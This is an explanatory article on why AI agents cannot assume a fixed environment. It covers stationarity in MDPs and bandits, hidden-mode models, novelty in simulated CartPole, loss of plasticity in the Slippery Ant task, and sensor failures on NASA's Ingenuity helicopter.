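# How an AI agent's environment changes, and why agents cannot assume a fixed universe

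## What an agent assumes about its environment

An agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions. Its environment is everything outside it that produces those observations and responds to those actions. To choose well, an agent relies on some model of its environment, which a designer wrote or the agent learned. Every such model is built on assumptions about what can exist, how events follow from actions, what the sensors measure and what the agent can do. The assumption of a fixed universe is that all of these stay as they were when the agent was designed.

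Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, rests on a closely related assumption called stationarity. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) describes this assumption as fundamental to the field and often reasonable, but "seldom true in practice".

### The loop of observation, action and reward

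At each step, a robot that delivers parcels on a university campus receives an observation, such as a camera image or a battery reading, and picks an action, such as driving on, turning or waiting. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward, a number that the designers have tied to what they want. The robot might earn 10 points for delivering a parcel on time, with a small deduction for every minute on the road.

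The standard formal description of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of agents that go on learning in changing environments, write it as a tuple ⟨S, A, p, r, γ⟩. S is the set of possible states, where a state is a full description of the environment at one moment: the robot's position, its battery charge, which gates are open, where each cyclist is. A is the set of actions. The transition function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the environment passes to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and the reward function r(s, a) gives the expected reward for doing so. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much a reward loses in value for each step of delay. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

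G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

by its choice of policy, the rule that fixes which action it takes. "Markov" means that p needs only the present state and action. How the robot came to be at the corner makes no difference, provided that the state really is a full description.

Because no robot receives the full state, a partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds an observation function x(o | s), the probability of observation o when the environment is in state s. A shut gate behind a building is part of the state but doesn't appear in the camera image, so the robot has to form a belief about the gate from its history.

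An MDP is stationary when none of these functions takes the date as an input. If p is stationary, braking on a given surface at a given speed is as likely to succeed in January as in June. If r is stationary, a parcel delivered on time always earns 10 points, and if x is stationary, the same scene always produces the same images with the same probabilities. The sets S and A also keep the same members. A stationary environment can still contain a great deal of movement and chance. Gates open and shut and cyclists come and go, but these are changes of state under fixed laws.

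### Four things that a fixed universe holds constant

The assumption covers the possible states, the laws, the sensors and the actions, and each can fail separately.

If the robot's state description has one slot per gate, with the values "open" and "shut", it cannot represent a new gate that opens only for a radio tag, so the assumed set of possible states is incomplete. The assumed laws fail when ice forms and a braking command that used to stop the robot in one metre now takes three. A knock that turns the camera by two degrees changes the sensor mapping, so the kerb appears in the wrong place. The assumed actions fail when a wheel motor burns out and "turn left" no longer turns the robot left. Rewards can also change, for example if the university begins to care more about noise than about speed. That is more a change in what people want from the robot than a change in its universe, though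 the mathematics treats r in the same way as p.

The robot may be unable to tell whether it is on ice or has a crooked camera, because in both cases it expects to stop short of the kerb and hits it. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, list this as a separate kind of difficulty, in which the same observations fit several explanations of what changed and the agent needs to keep considering each one until further evidence separates them.

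Change over time (non-stationarity) is also different from variety between places (heterogeneity). A manufacturer might sell the robot to forty campuses, each with its own unchanging map and slopes. Training on many varied environments prepares a robot for the forty-first campus, but it helps less if the robot's own campus changes in the middle of term. Run and Ding point out that a model can generalise well to new fixed tasks and still fail when a task changes halfway, and that the reverse also happens. They study models with frozen parameters, which adapt only through the record of past interaction in their input. The hard case for such a model is a record that mixes evidence from before and after the change, because adding more data then doesn't necessarily make the record more useful.

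### Scope, driver and form of change

Khetarpal and colleagues classify change by its scope and its driver, and add assumptions about its form. The scope is the set of components that depend on time, which can be any subset of the states, the actions, the reward function r, the transition function p, the observation function x and the set of possible observations. The driver is the cause of the change. Passive change, such as ice forming, happens whatever the agent does, active change depends on the agent's actions, and hybrid change combines the two.

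Chandak and colleagues give an example of active change that applies to the delivery robot with little alteration. Each day the robot can do its round slowly, for a reward of 8, or fast, for a reward of 10, but a fast round wears the motors and lowers both rewards by, say, 1 per cent from the next day on. On any given day the fast reward is still a quarter higher than the slow one, so a method that attributes the decline to outside causes and picks the best option for current conditions goes fast every day. After 23 fast rounds the fast reward has dropped below 8, the reward the robot would still be getting if it had always gone slowly. By the 48th day, a robot that always goes slowly has earned more in total. The tracking method would wear out the robot even if it estimated each day's rewards perfectly, because it is wrong about what makes them fall.

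As to form, gradual change obeys a speed limit. There is a constant C such that any component f, for any input i, satisfies

|f(i, t) − f(i, t′)| < C·|t − t′|.

If the chance of braking in time drifts by less than 0.001 a day, month-old data are off by less than about 0.03, and the robot can keep using them if it allows a margin for that error. Under piecewise change, f stays constant between sudden jumps. The agent then has to find the last jump, because data collected since then are fully reliable but earlier data may be worthless. Run and Ding add patterns that recur, like term and vacation, for which an agent should keep its old data.

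An agent has to make some assumption of this sort because, as Khetarpal and colleagues note, an environment that changes arbitrarily gives no consistent signal to learn from. Researchers have not settled how to choose among these assumptions. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical challenges, finds it unlikely that one continual-learning algorithm will do well in all environments, and lists which structures suit which algorithm as an open problem.

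Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, instead classify change by why the distribution of an agent's observations shifts. One cause is dynamics that do not reach equilibrium within the agent's lifetime. A robot in its first term keeps entering parts of the campus it has never visited, and as it learns, its changing policy takes it to other places. The other cause is intervention, by the agent or by someone else. In their example, someone locks some doors in a labyrinth, which can change the best route drastically. They conjecture that such interventions usually change only one or a few variables, provided that the agent describes the world in suitable terms. Their main evidence is that people can often explain a change in a single sentence, which is suggestive but far from a measurement. The two causes overlap, and agents that learn from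 one another's behaviour can keep a world out of equilibrium indefinitely.

Dynamics can be unsettled even if p never changes. The campus can obey the same laws throughout while the robot's experience of it keeps changing, and those changes would continue for a robot with too little memory to hold the whole campus.

### A changed law or a missing variable

Whether an environment's laws count as changing depends partly on how its state is defined. Khetarpal and colleagues state that any MDP whose p and r change over time can be rewritten as a POMDP whose laws never change. The rewritten version replaces the state s with the pair ŝ = (s, t), where t is the time, and lets the agent observe only s. The changing function p(s′ | s, a, t) then becomes the unchanging function p(ŝ′ | ŝ, a).

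Suppose the short route from the robot's depot crosses a bridge. Until day 60, the robot gets across without delay with probability 0.9. On day 60 the university moves a market onto the bridge, and the probability falls to 0.2. If the state is described only as "at the depot", the law has changed, but if it is described as "at the depot on day t", a single law covers the whole period, with the value 0.9 for t below 60 and 0.2 from then on.

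A more useful version replaces the date by the thing that matters, the market. Choi, Yeung and Zhang, in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposed such a model, the hidden-mode MDP, with lift control as a motivating case (a lift has a morning rush, an evening rush and quiet hours). The environment is always in one of a few modes, each with its own p and r, and the modes follow one another at random with fixed probabilities. The agent cannot observe the mode. To rewrite this as an ordinary POMDP, one takes pairs of mode and state as the hidden states and multiplies the probability of the mode change by the probability of the state change. If the market comes or goes with probability 0.1 per trip, the robot that sets out over the bridge faces these odds:

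| Bridge now | Across, clear next | Across, crowded next | Stuck, clear next | Stuck, crowded next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Crowded | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

These eight numbers never change. We can say that the world changed or that the robot lacks a variable for the market, and both describe the same facts. Khetarpal and colleagues treat the two descriptions as complementary. Describing the functions as changing fits the agent's own perspective, while describing part of the state as hidden makes it easier to prove what a learning method converges to.

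A robot without the variable averages over both modes and learns that the bridge works with probability 0.55, which is wrong in both modes. A robot that has the variable and knows the relevant probabilities can apply Bayes' rule. If it starts from even odds, one delay raises its probability for the market to 0.89. Allowing for a possible switch before the next trip lowers that to 0.81, and the robot's forecast that the bridge will work on that trip falls to 0.33. If the first crossing is quick instead, the forecast rises to 0.73.

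Even that robot can go wrong. Suppose the long way round gets it there on time with probability 0.6. After a delay on the bridge, the robot takes the long way, which gives it no evidence about the bridge. Its forecast of being on time by the bridge drifts back up towards 0.55 but never passes 0.6. If it only compares forecasts for the next trip, it never tries the bridge again. To find out whether the bridge has improved, it has to take the bridge even though the long way has the better forecast.

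The calculation also assumed that somebody had told the robot about the two modes and their probabilities, which the rewriting does not do. The problem is worse when the added variable is time. A clock would let the robot observe t, but each value of t occurs only once, so the robot cannot use its experience on day 59 to predict day 60 unless something links the two days. Chandak and colleagues make a related objection to treating a changing environment as one vast stationary POMDP. The usual methods for a single unending run require that the agent can always return to every state, and no agent can return to a past year. They instead assume that the environment changes in a fixed way, so their approach still depends on something staying the same.

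The computation required is a further obstacle. With M modes, N states and K actions, Choi and colleagues count N²MK + M² parameters in the hidden-mode model and M²N²K in the equivalent POMDP. Their test problem, two traffic lights at a narrowed road, has 8 states, 3 modes and 2 actions, which gives 393 parameters for the hidden-mode model and 1,152 for the POMDP. On larger problems, with several hundred states and a few modes, their method learned the model, but the general POMDP method did not finish in a reasonable time. They used a 1990s workstation, so the running times mean little now, but hardware is only part of the difficulty. *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* reports that solving hidden-mode problems exactly is PSPACE-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems that can be solved with a reasonable amount of memory.

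The hidden-mode model also has a limited range. *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* (2020) notes that the model assumes a small number of modes and infrequent switches, so it fits poorly when the change comes from other learners, because each new policy they adopt would count as a new mode.

### When is a bandit non-stationary?

A definition of non-stationarity that depends on how a problem is described is unreliable if the same facts can be described as either stationary or non-stationary. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023) showed this in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* for bandits, the simplest decision problems in the field. A bandit (named after slot machines) has no states. The agent repeatedly picks one of several options and observes only that option's reward. By convention, a bandit is non-stationary when its reward distribution changes over time. *Non-Stationary Latent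 Auto-Regressive Bandits* (2024) follows this convention and counts any bandit whose rewards depend on an evolving hidden state as non-stationary.

Each morning the robot chooses between a canal path, which gets it there on time with probability 0.8, and a tunnel. Every night a fair coin decides whether the tunnel will be certain to work the next day or certain to fail. Any series of trips would fit two descriptions of this bandit equally well. The bandit is non-stationary if the tunnel's success probability is described as switching between 0 and 1, and stationary if the tunnel is described as working with probability 0.5 every day.

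The choice of description affects how researchers grade agents. Regret is how far an agent falls short of a benchmark, and dynamic regret compares the agent with an oracle that knows the result of each morning's coin toss. The oracle earns 0.9 a day on average. The robot's best strategy is to take the canal path every day, which earns 0.8. Even a robot that plays perfectly therefore adds 0.1 to its regret every day. That gap measures the value of seeing into the tunnel, not how well the robot learns. Some algorithms make a similar mistake. Thompson sampling draws a guess about each option from the agent's current beliefs and picks the option with the best guess. Liu and colleagues show that several variants for changing environments would enter the tunnel on at least half of all mornings, because they guess at its current condition. Ordinary Thompson sampling, which works from the tunnel's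 average of 0.5, would never enter it.

Their own definition refers only to what an agent could experience. A bandit is stationary if, for any list of actions, the joint distribution of the rewards is the same no matter which separate days the agent takes them on. The tunnel is stationary by this test if a coin toss decides its condition every night, or if a single toss decides it permanently. If the coin is tossed again each night only with probability 0.1, the bandit is non-stationary. Results one day apart then have a correlation of 0.9, and results thirty days apart have a correlation of about 0.04, so the joint distribution depends on which days the agent chooses.

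That intermediate case is stationary in the usual sense for stochastic processes, which requires only that shifting the whole record by a week leaves its statistics unchanged. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (2022) had already noted that the two senses differ. It defined a stationary bandit as one whose rewards are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint distribution. Liu and colleagues found that even this definition depends too much on hidden facts, because whether rewards are exchangeable can depend on correlations between the rewards of different options on the same day, which an agent that picks one option a day never observes.

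The definition seems right for its problem, but that problem is narrow. In a bandit as Liu and colleagues define it, the agent's choices don't affect the rewards on offer, so all change is passive and the definition doesn't cover the worn motors. *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics* (2026) studies bandits in which past actions affect a hidden state that influences later rewards. In these bandits, comparing the same list of actions on different days is no longer a sufficient test, because the result also depends on what the agent did in between.

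## A simulated pole and a simulated ant under changed physics

In a simulator, the experimenter sets the physical laws and so knows whether they have changed. CartPole, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, is one of the simplest simulated worlds. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and every 0.02 seconds the agent pushes the cart left or right. The agent fails when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the middle of its track.

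*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) uses this task to work out which changes in a world count as new and which of them matter. The agent never observes the world's parameters: gravity (normally 9.8), the cart's mass (1.0), the pole's mass per unit of length (0.1), the pole's length (1.0), the force of a push (10) and a sideways force on the cart, like a steady wind (0). It observes four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The sensors report these correctly throughout, so if gravity doubles, the agent can find out only from the way the pole moves.

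### Novelty in the world, the observations and the agent

Boult and colleagues define novelty separately for the world, the observations and the agent. The definitions for the world and the observations refer to the agent's experience E, a list of every world state the agent has been through. An outside observer keeps this list, and it has nothing to do with what the agent remembers. A world state w̌ is a world novelty if even the most similar state on the list differs from it by more than a set threshold:

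min over w in E of D_w(w, w̌) > δ_w

An observation novelty must pass the same test, but with a measure D_o that compares only sensor readings. An agent novelty occurs when the agent cannot match the observation to any of its internal states or matches it to a state that its designers reserved for unfamiliar input.

A change in the world may not show up in an agent's observations. For example, if a second, invisible cart rolls along without ever affecting the first, no observation can reveal a change in it. Observations can also seem new when the world hasn't changed, as when a transmission glitch makes a familiar, motionless scene look different. An agent with no internal state for unfamiliar input ignores every novelty, which may or may not hurt it.

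### Dissimilarity and regret

To apply these definitions, one needs a way to measure how different two worlds are. The plain distance between two lists of parameters won't do. It would treat a gravity of 10.8 and a pole length of 2.0 as equal departures, since each is 1.0 away from normal. Boult and colleagues compare what happens next instead. They take the observed states x̌ₜ that an agent meets in the new world w̌, put both worlds into that state, apply the same push in both and see how far apart the next observations are:

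D_o(w, w̌) = average over t of [P(T(M(w, x̌ₜ), a*ₜ)) − P(T(M(w̌, x̌ₜ), a*ₜ))]²

Here M(w, x) is the world w with its four observable values set to x, T is the law of motion that gives the next world state, P is the sensor mapping that picks out the four observable numbers, and a*ₜ is the best push according to the old world w. Both worlds start from the same observed state and receive the same push, so any difference between the results comes from the hidden parameters. The measure is in effect the prediction error of an agent that has mastered the old physics and now works in the new one. For example, if the push is really 12 and the agent assumes 10, its forecast of the change in the cart's speed is a sixth too small whenever the pole is upright.

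Regret measures the harm:

R(wₜ, aₜ) = ℓ(wₜ, aₜ) − ℓ(wₜ, a*ₜ)

The loss ℓ is 1 if the next step takes the pole or the cart out of bounds and 0 otherwise. This time a*ₜ is the best push in the agent's actual world. An agent can only estimate its regret, because computing it exactly requires knowing the true world.

### Wrong physics that did no harm

The agent in the experiments looks one step ahead. It simulates both pushes with its assumed parameters and picks the one that should leave the pole closest to upright. Its score for each push depends almost entirely on the pole's angle and not at all on the cart's position. The agent never updates its parameters. Boult and colleagues gave it wrong parameters and measured both quantities.

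Averaged over 20 starting states, the prediction error grew, as expected, with the gap between the assumed value and the true one, for both the push force and the sideways force. But over a wide range, an agent with wrong values for gravity, pole length or push force balanced the pole as well as an agent with the right ones, which the paper calls surprising. Agents failed at the extremes of the push force, where a push is either too weak to counter gravity or so strong that a single one swings the pole out of bounds. No agent could have succeeded there, so by the formula the regret is zero even though the pole falls.

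For the sideways force, however, performance dropped steadily as the true value moved away from the assumed one, because the force directly affects which push is right. Once the force exceeds 10, the strength of a push, the pole will fall whatever the agent does.

Symmetry probably explains most of the contrast. When the pole leans right, the agent should generally push right to bring the cart back under it, and that remains true under stronger gravity. The agent has only two actions, so it only has to pick the better one, regardless of how much better it is. A steady wind breaks the symmetry between left and right and shifts the point at which the agent should switch directions.

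This makes prediction error sensitive to change but a poor indicator of danger, and a higher threshold would not fix that. If the agent assumes a push of 10 and the actual push is 12, it gets the total force on the cart wrong by 2 at every step. It is wrong by the same amount if it assumes no wind and there is a sideways force of 2. In the same states, both mistakes produce the same squared error, yet the agent can ignore the stronger push, while the wind lowers its performance. The error from the push reverses whenever the push changes direction, while the error from the wind always points the same way, and squaring the error removes this difference.

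An agent can detect novelty by monitoring its results instead of its forecasts. Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) built *NovPhy*, a set of tests based on the physics game Angry Birds in which every novelty requires a new solution. They point out that this makes novelty trivial to detect, since the agent only has to check whether its old solution still works. This check would never raise an alarm over a harmless change in gravity, but in CartPole it would raise one only after the pole had fallen, because the loss stays at 0 until then.

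A third use of prediction errors is to correct the agent's model of the physics. Boult and colleagues suggest an agent that estimates the hidden parameters from its observations, and *Adaptive World Models* (Gospodinov, Shaj and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to harder tasks. It starts from Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its world and trains its policy on experience imagined inside that model, and adds a variable for the current conditions, which the agent infers from a buffer of recent transitions. On simulated robots with disturbed joints or altered body masses, the modified agent outperformed plain Dreamer and sometimes rivalled a version that was given the conditions. Plain Dreamer could in principle have stored the conditions in its general-purpose hidden state, treating the changing law as a missing variable, but in practice learning was easier when the conditions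 had a separate variable.

### Novelty defined by the environment

Under Boult and colleagues' definitions, the same strength of gravity may be new to one agent and familiar to another. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) object in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* that this rules out comparing agents fairly, because two agents face the same novelty only if they have had identical experiences. They define novelty as the difference between two environments, regardless of which agent is in them or when the change happens.

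Their formal language describes the rules of an environment and the generator that produces its scenarios. A change is a sequence of edits to that description. The 30 R-transformations they define edit the rules, while T-transformations edit the generator, including the starting states and how performance is scored. In their extended version of CartPole, which has several carts and loose blocks, one set of edits gives every agent a budget of 100 for pushing and deducts the force of each push from it. Another tips every pole by 5 units of angle every 20 units of time. A third doubles the blocks' starting speed.

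In the NovPhy tests, Gamage and colleagues gave eleven programs and a group of human players the same eight novelties. The humans did far better and adapted faster. Because the humans and the programs had almost no experience in common, the comparison works only if novelty is a property of the game rather than of each player's experience.

A defender of the experience-based view can reply that a list of edits doesn't show whether the changes matter to an agent. Stronger gravity and a sideways wind each change one number in the rules, and only measuring their effects on an agent can tell them apart. Molineaux and colleagues concede that their language doesn't cover what an agent can observe, so it can't describe a robot losing its satellite positioning. They also concede that a change's category can depend on how a person chose to write down the environment, and this problem gets worse for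 agents that have learned their own descriptions. Boult and colleagues add that any procedure for generating novelties from a fixed set of ingredients itself defines a closed world.

The dissimilarity measure requires a reference agent that performs well in the old world. Where no optimal agent exists, Boult and colleagues accept that the result depends on which agent the researcher picks.

The dispute seems smaller in practice than in theory. In their own experiments, Boult and colleagues define each change as a new value for an environment parameter, then examine how it affects an agent. That order seems right for testing, but an agent at work can't see which parameters have changed and must rely on its own experience.

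### An ant on changing ground

The CartPole agent never learned anything from its new worlds. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied agents that have to learn again after every change. One of their tests, which later papers call Slippery Ant, uses a simulated four-legged robot. The agent controls the torque at the robot's eight joints in episodes of up to 1,000 time steps. It earns reward for moving forwards and 1 point for each time step, and loses reward for large actions and hard contact with the ground.

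After every 2 million steps, at the next break between episodes, the simulator draws a new coefficient of friction between the ant's feet and the floor. It draws from 0.02 to 2.00 on a logarithmic scale, so half of the draws fall below 0.2. The change is passive and piecewise, and the agent gets no signal of it. A gait that works on a floor with good grip is unlikely to be the fastest on a slippery one, so the agent has to adjust its gait each time.

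The learner was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm. PPO collects a batch of experience with its current policy, then shifts the policy by a limited amount towards actions that turned out better than expected. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units. When a learner copes with Slippery Ant, its performance drops at each change of friction and then recovers. Averaged over 100 runs, standard PPO performed well for the first 2 million steps and then kept getting worse.

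PPO also failed without any changes in friction. In 30 runs of 50 million steps at constant friction, Dohare and colleagues found that performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. Performance collapsed because the agent's improving policy kept changing the data it learned from, even though the physics stayed fixed. Researchers typically stop training on this task at about 3 million steps, roughly when performance begins to fall.

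### How a network loses plasticity

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new things, while forgetting is the loss of what it has already learned. PPO showed both on constant ground, where it lost a good gait and then could not learn one again.

A new network starts with small random weights. Its units respond to different things, and some are likely to be useful whatever the task. Dohare and colleagues found three kinds of damage that built up as training fitted the weights to the task at hand.

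The usual type of unit outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. If that happens for every input, the error signal through the unit is also zero, so the weights leading into it stop changing and the unit may never recover. In a series of 800 digit-recognition tasks, up to a quarter of the units became inactive this way, and in the ant's network most units went dormant. The network's weights also keep growing. Large weights tend to make the error steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, so a step small enough for the steep directions makes almost no progress in the flat ones. The units that remain active become more alike, which leaves the network fewer distinct features to combine. Each new task starts with the weights from the last one, so the starting point gets worse every time.

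Adam, the standard method for sizing PPO's updates, made matters worse. It divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. By default, the newest gradient has a weight of 0.1 in the first average but only 0.001 in the second. If gradients have long been around 1 and a gradient of 100 arrives, the first average jumps to 10.9, the square root of the second rises to only about 3.3, and the update is 3.3 times its normal size. If both weights are 0.01, the same gradient produces an update about a fifth of the normal size. Dohare and colleagues called PPO with equal weights "tuned" PPO. It performed much better than the standard version, but its performance still declined after the first two changes of friction.

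A reinforcement learner also produces its own data, so a bad score can mean that it has stopped learning or that it has stopped collecting useful data. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge this problem and avoid it in their tests on images. They trained networks to tell two kinds of object apart, with a new pair for each of thousands of tasks in a row. The tasks were equally hard on average, and the network had no influence on which pictures it saw. Accuracy reached up to 88 per cent on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it had fallen close to or below that of a linear network (one with no hidden layers).

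The three kinds of damage accompany the loss of plasticity but may not fully explain it. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, left all three at about the same level as ordinary training, but the network lost plasticity faster.

### What weight decay and continual backpropagation restored

Weight decay, also known as L2 regularization, pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step. Adding it to tuned PPO largely preserved the ant's ability to adapt to new friction. But it worked only at a fairly high setting, which made the weights very small and kept the agent from committing to good behaviour. On a similar task with a walking robot, performance still declined somewhat.

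Continual backpropagation, the method that Dohare and colleagues proposed, also replaces units that contribute little. For each hidden unit it keeps a running score

u ← 0.99·u + 0.01·|h|·Σ|w|

where h is the unit's output and the sum covers the weights w that lead out of it. At intervals it picks the lowest-scoring unit in a layer and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement doesn't disturb what the network currently does. A unit with no outgoing weight would score zero and be the next to go, so new units have protection for a set number of updates.

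For the ant, continual backpropagation replaced 0.01% of the unprotected units per update and protected new units for 10,000 updates. In a layer of 256 units, this means about one replacement every 78 updates in the long run, with half the units protected at any time. PPO with continual backpropagation and a small amount of weight decay performed better overall than PPO with weight decay alone, and on constant ground it kept improving until the end of the experiment. Without weight decay, the performance of continual backpropagation depended heavily on the settings, so its published results always include weight decay.

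The paper concludes that only methods that keep injecting randomness maintain plasticity indefinitely. Its own ant results don't quite support this, because weight decay largely worked without injecting any. An earlier preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), more cautiously reported that PPO with continual backpropagation did "almost as well as it does initially" and left open why some plasticity was still lost. Neither continual backpropagation nor weight decay protects old knowledge, so an ant that returns to a floor it has walked on before may have to learn its gait again.

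### Later explanations of the collapse

Work since 2024 has confirmed that the ant collapses, but researchers still disagree about why. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025), which includes Slippery Ant among its tests, attributes the loss of plasticity to spectral collapse. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) find no consensus in the literature and counter-examples to many of the proposed causes. They repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds, saw the same collapse of standard PPO, and traced it to a quantity that earlier work on the ant had not reported.

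For tasks like this, PPO's network outputs a mean μ, and the algorithm draws the torque from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. This randomness lets the agent explore, and σ tends to shrink as training goes on. The gradient of the log-probability of an action a with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ². A typical action lies about σ away from the mean, so the gradient scales as 1/σ, while the curvature of the objective scales as 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, gradients become about 10 times as large and the curvature about 100 times. Simple gradient descent becomes unstable when the step size exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, so a step size that was safe at the start can later be far too big.

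Grieco and colleagues proved versions of these relationships for PPO under fairly mild assumptions. They also tested the relationships on a simulated robot arm by resetting σ every 500 rounds of training. The fitted exponents were slightly above 1 for the gradient and close to 2 for the curvature.

Two of their experiments on the ant give evidence about the cause of the collapse. In one, they let σ shrink exactly as in standard PPO but cut the step size in proportion to σ². The collapse disappeared, but the ant still failed to adapt. Its reward stuck at a little over 2,000, while other methods reached about 4,000. It may have explored too little to find a new gait, like the delivery robot that stopped trying the bridge. The smaller step size could also have slowed its learning, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. In the other experiment, they ran standard PPO but made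 σ follow the path it had taken under weight decay, leaving the weights otherwise unconstrained. PPO then did about as well as with weight decay itself.

Grieco and colleagues also corrected the ranking of the remedies. Dohare and colleagues had scored each policy with its random exploration switched on, and the amount of exploration differed between methods. When Grieco and colleagues switched exploration off and used only each final policy's mean action, continual backpropagation with weight decay scored about 20 per cent lower than weight decay alone. Plain PPO with the borrowed σ matched weight decay.

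They conclude that the spread, σ, alone explains why the remedies work. That fits the ant, but it can't explain loss of plasticity in general, since image classification networks also lost plasticity and have no σ. A safer conclusion is that some of what looked like an inability to learn in Slippery Ant was a failure to explore combined with oversized updates.

The practical lesson also has some support from experiments with a robot arm. Grieco and colleagues trained the simulated arm to reach targets, then locked its first joint and continued training. Policies whose σ was reset to 1 when the joint was locked adapted far better than those without a reset. On a real arm, the average score over 50 targets was 0.045 with the reset and about −0.01 without it. They tested only one trained policy per method on the real arm, so those results show little about how much the benefit varies between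 training runs.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether noise makes plasticity loss worse. They used a different algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), to train agents on three simulated control tasks, and added controlled amounts of noise to the observations and actions. Noise could speed up plasticity loss in harder tasks but help preserve plasticity in easier ones. The loss was most pronounced early in training, unlike the slow build-up over many tasks that Dohare and colleagues described. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, and they helped more as the noise in the observations increased. In the most difficult noisy settings, the main failure was instead that the agent's estimates of future reward, which it updates from its own earlier estimates, became unstable.

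## Sensors that failed on a Mars helicopter and drifted in a gas detector

In CartPole and Slippery Ant, the physics changed while the sensors kept working correctly. On real machines, the world can behave as before while the sensor mapping (the rule that links a state of the world to what the agent observes) changes. If a sensor dies and engineers notice, they know a repair is needed. A slow change is harder to deal with because the readings stay plausible, and the agent can mistake a change in its sensor for a change in the world.

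### A dead inclinometer on Mars

Ingenuity, a helicopter weighing less than two kilograms, landed on Mars with NASA's Perseverance rover in February 2021. NASA had planned up to five test flights over 30 days in the Martian spring. By June 2022, when winter had come, the helicopter had made 28 flights, according to *Mars helicopter Ingenuity has a dead sensor* (Dinner, 2022).

Dust in the air and short, cold days left the helicopter with too little energy to heat itself through the night, so it shut down every evening. Its internal temperature fell to about −80 °C and its electronics reset. Håvard Grip, the chief pilot, wrote in NASA's *Keeping Our Sense of Direction* that many of the components could not be counted on to survive such cold, and that the temperature swings between day and night added stress. When the team checked the helicopter before its next flight, the inclinometer, one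 of its navigation sensors, no longer worked. The cold seems the likely cause, though Grip did not claim to have established it.

Ingenuity used its inclinometer only before take-off. In flight, it relied on an inertial measurement unit (IMU) that measures accelerations and rates of rotation, a laser that measures the distance to the ground, and a camera that photographs the ground. The rates of rotation show only how the helicopter's tilt has changed, so the navigation software also needs to know the tilt at the start. The inclinometer measured this starting tilt with two accelerometers. On a body at rest, they register only gravity, and the direction of gravity relative to the body gives its roll (sideways tilt) and pitch (forward or backward tilt). On a slope of 5 degrees, for example, about 9 per cent of the pull of gravity acts along the helicopter's floor.

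### Translation at the interface

The IMU's accelerometers can also sense the direction of gravity when the helicopter is on the ground. Before the landing, the engineers had prepared a software patch in case the inclinometer failed. The patch intercepts the garbage packets from the failed sensor and replaces them with packets built from IMU data. The navigation code receives the same kind of input as before, so it needs no change.

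NASA gave no figure but expected the new tilt estimates to be "somewhat less accurate", because the IMU was not designed to measure tilt at rest. Space Explored's *Ingenuity makes flight 29 after fixing a dead sensor* reports that the helicopter made Flight 29 the following weekend, covering 179 metres in a little over a minute. Ingenuity flew 44 times after the failure, so the loss of accuracy was evidently tolerable.

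This kind of repair translates data between the sensor and the agent. The navigation code still receives the inputs it expects, so nobody has to rebuild the model that uses them. The repair was easy in this case because the engineers could see that the packets were invalid, another instrument measured the same quantity, and they knew how to convert its output. However, the translation also hides the loss of accuracy from all the downstream software. If that software weights its inputs by their expected precision, somebody also has to lower the precision value for the inclinometer.

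### A working camera over bare sand

Ingenuity's navigation failed on its last flight, on 18 January 2024, even though its camera worked. The helicopter estimated its horizontal speed by tracking visual features on the ground from one image to the next. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) explains that engineers had designed this system for flat, pebbly ground. By its last flights, Ingenuity had reached an area of steep, nearly featureless sand ripples.

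According to SpaceNews's report on the engineers' briefing, Ingenuity's navigation system began to have trouble on Flight 70. On Flight 71 the trouble forced an emergency landing, and the helicopter touched down at a horizontal speed of about 2.5 metres per second, five times what its designers had allowed for. It seemed undamaged. Flight 72 was a short vertical hop, partly to help the team determine the helicopter's location. Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres and started down after 19 seconds, but at about 20 seconds the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground, all four rotor blades had snapped, and it had stopped transmitting.

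The investigators consider this the most likely explanation, but they had little data from the moment of landing, and metal fatigue or unseen damage from Flight 71 could have contributed.

Ingenuity flew more than 30 times farther than planned and moved from pebbly ground to bare sand, so a difference between places became a change over time for the helicopter. A metre of sideways movement changes the camera image over pebbles but hardly changes it over bare sand, where a hovering helicopter and a drifting one receive nearly the same observations. The agent therefore learns much less about its speed from the same camera over sand. Strictly speaking, the observation function x(o | s) had not changed, and neither had the world, since the sand ripples were there before Ingenuity arrived.

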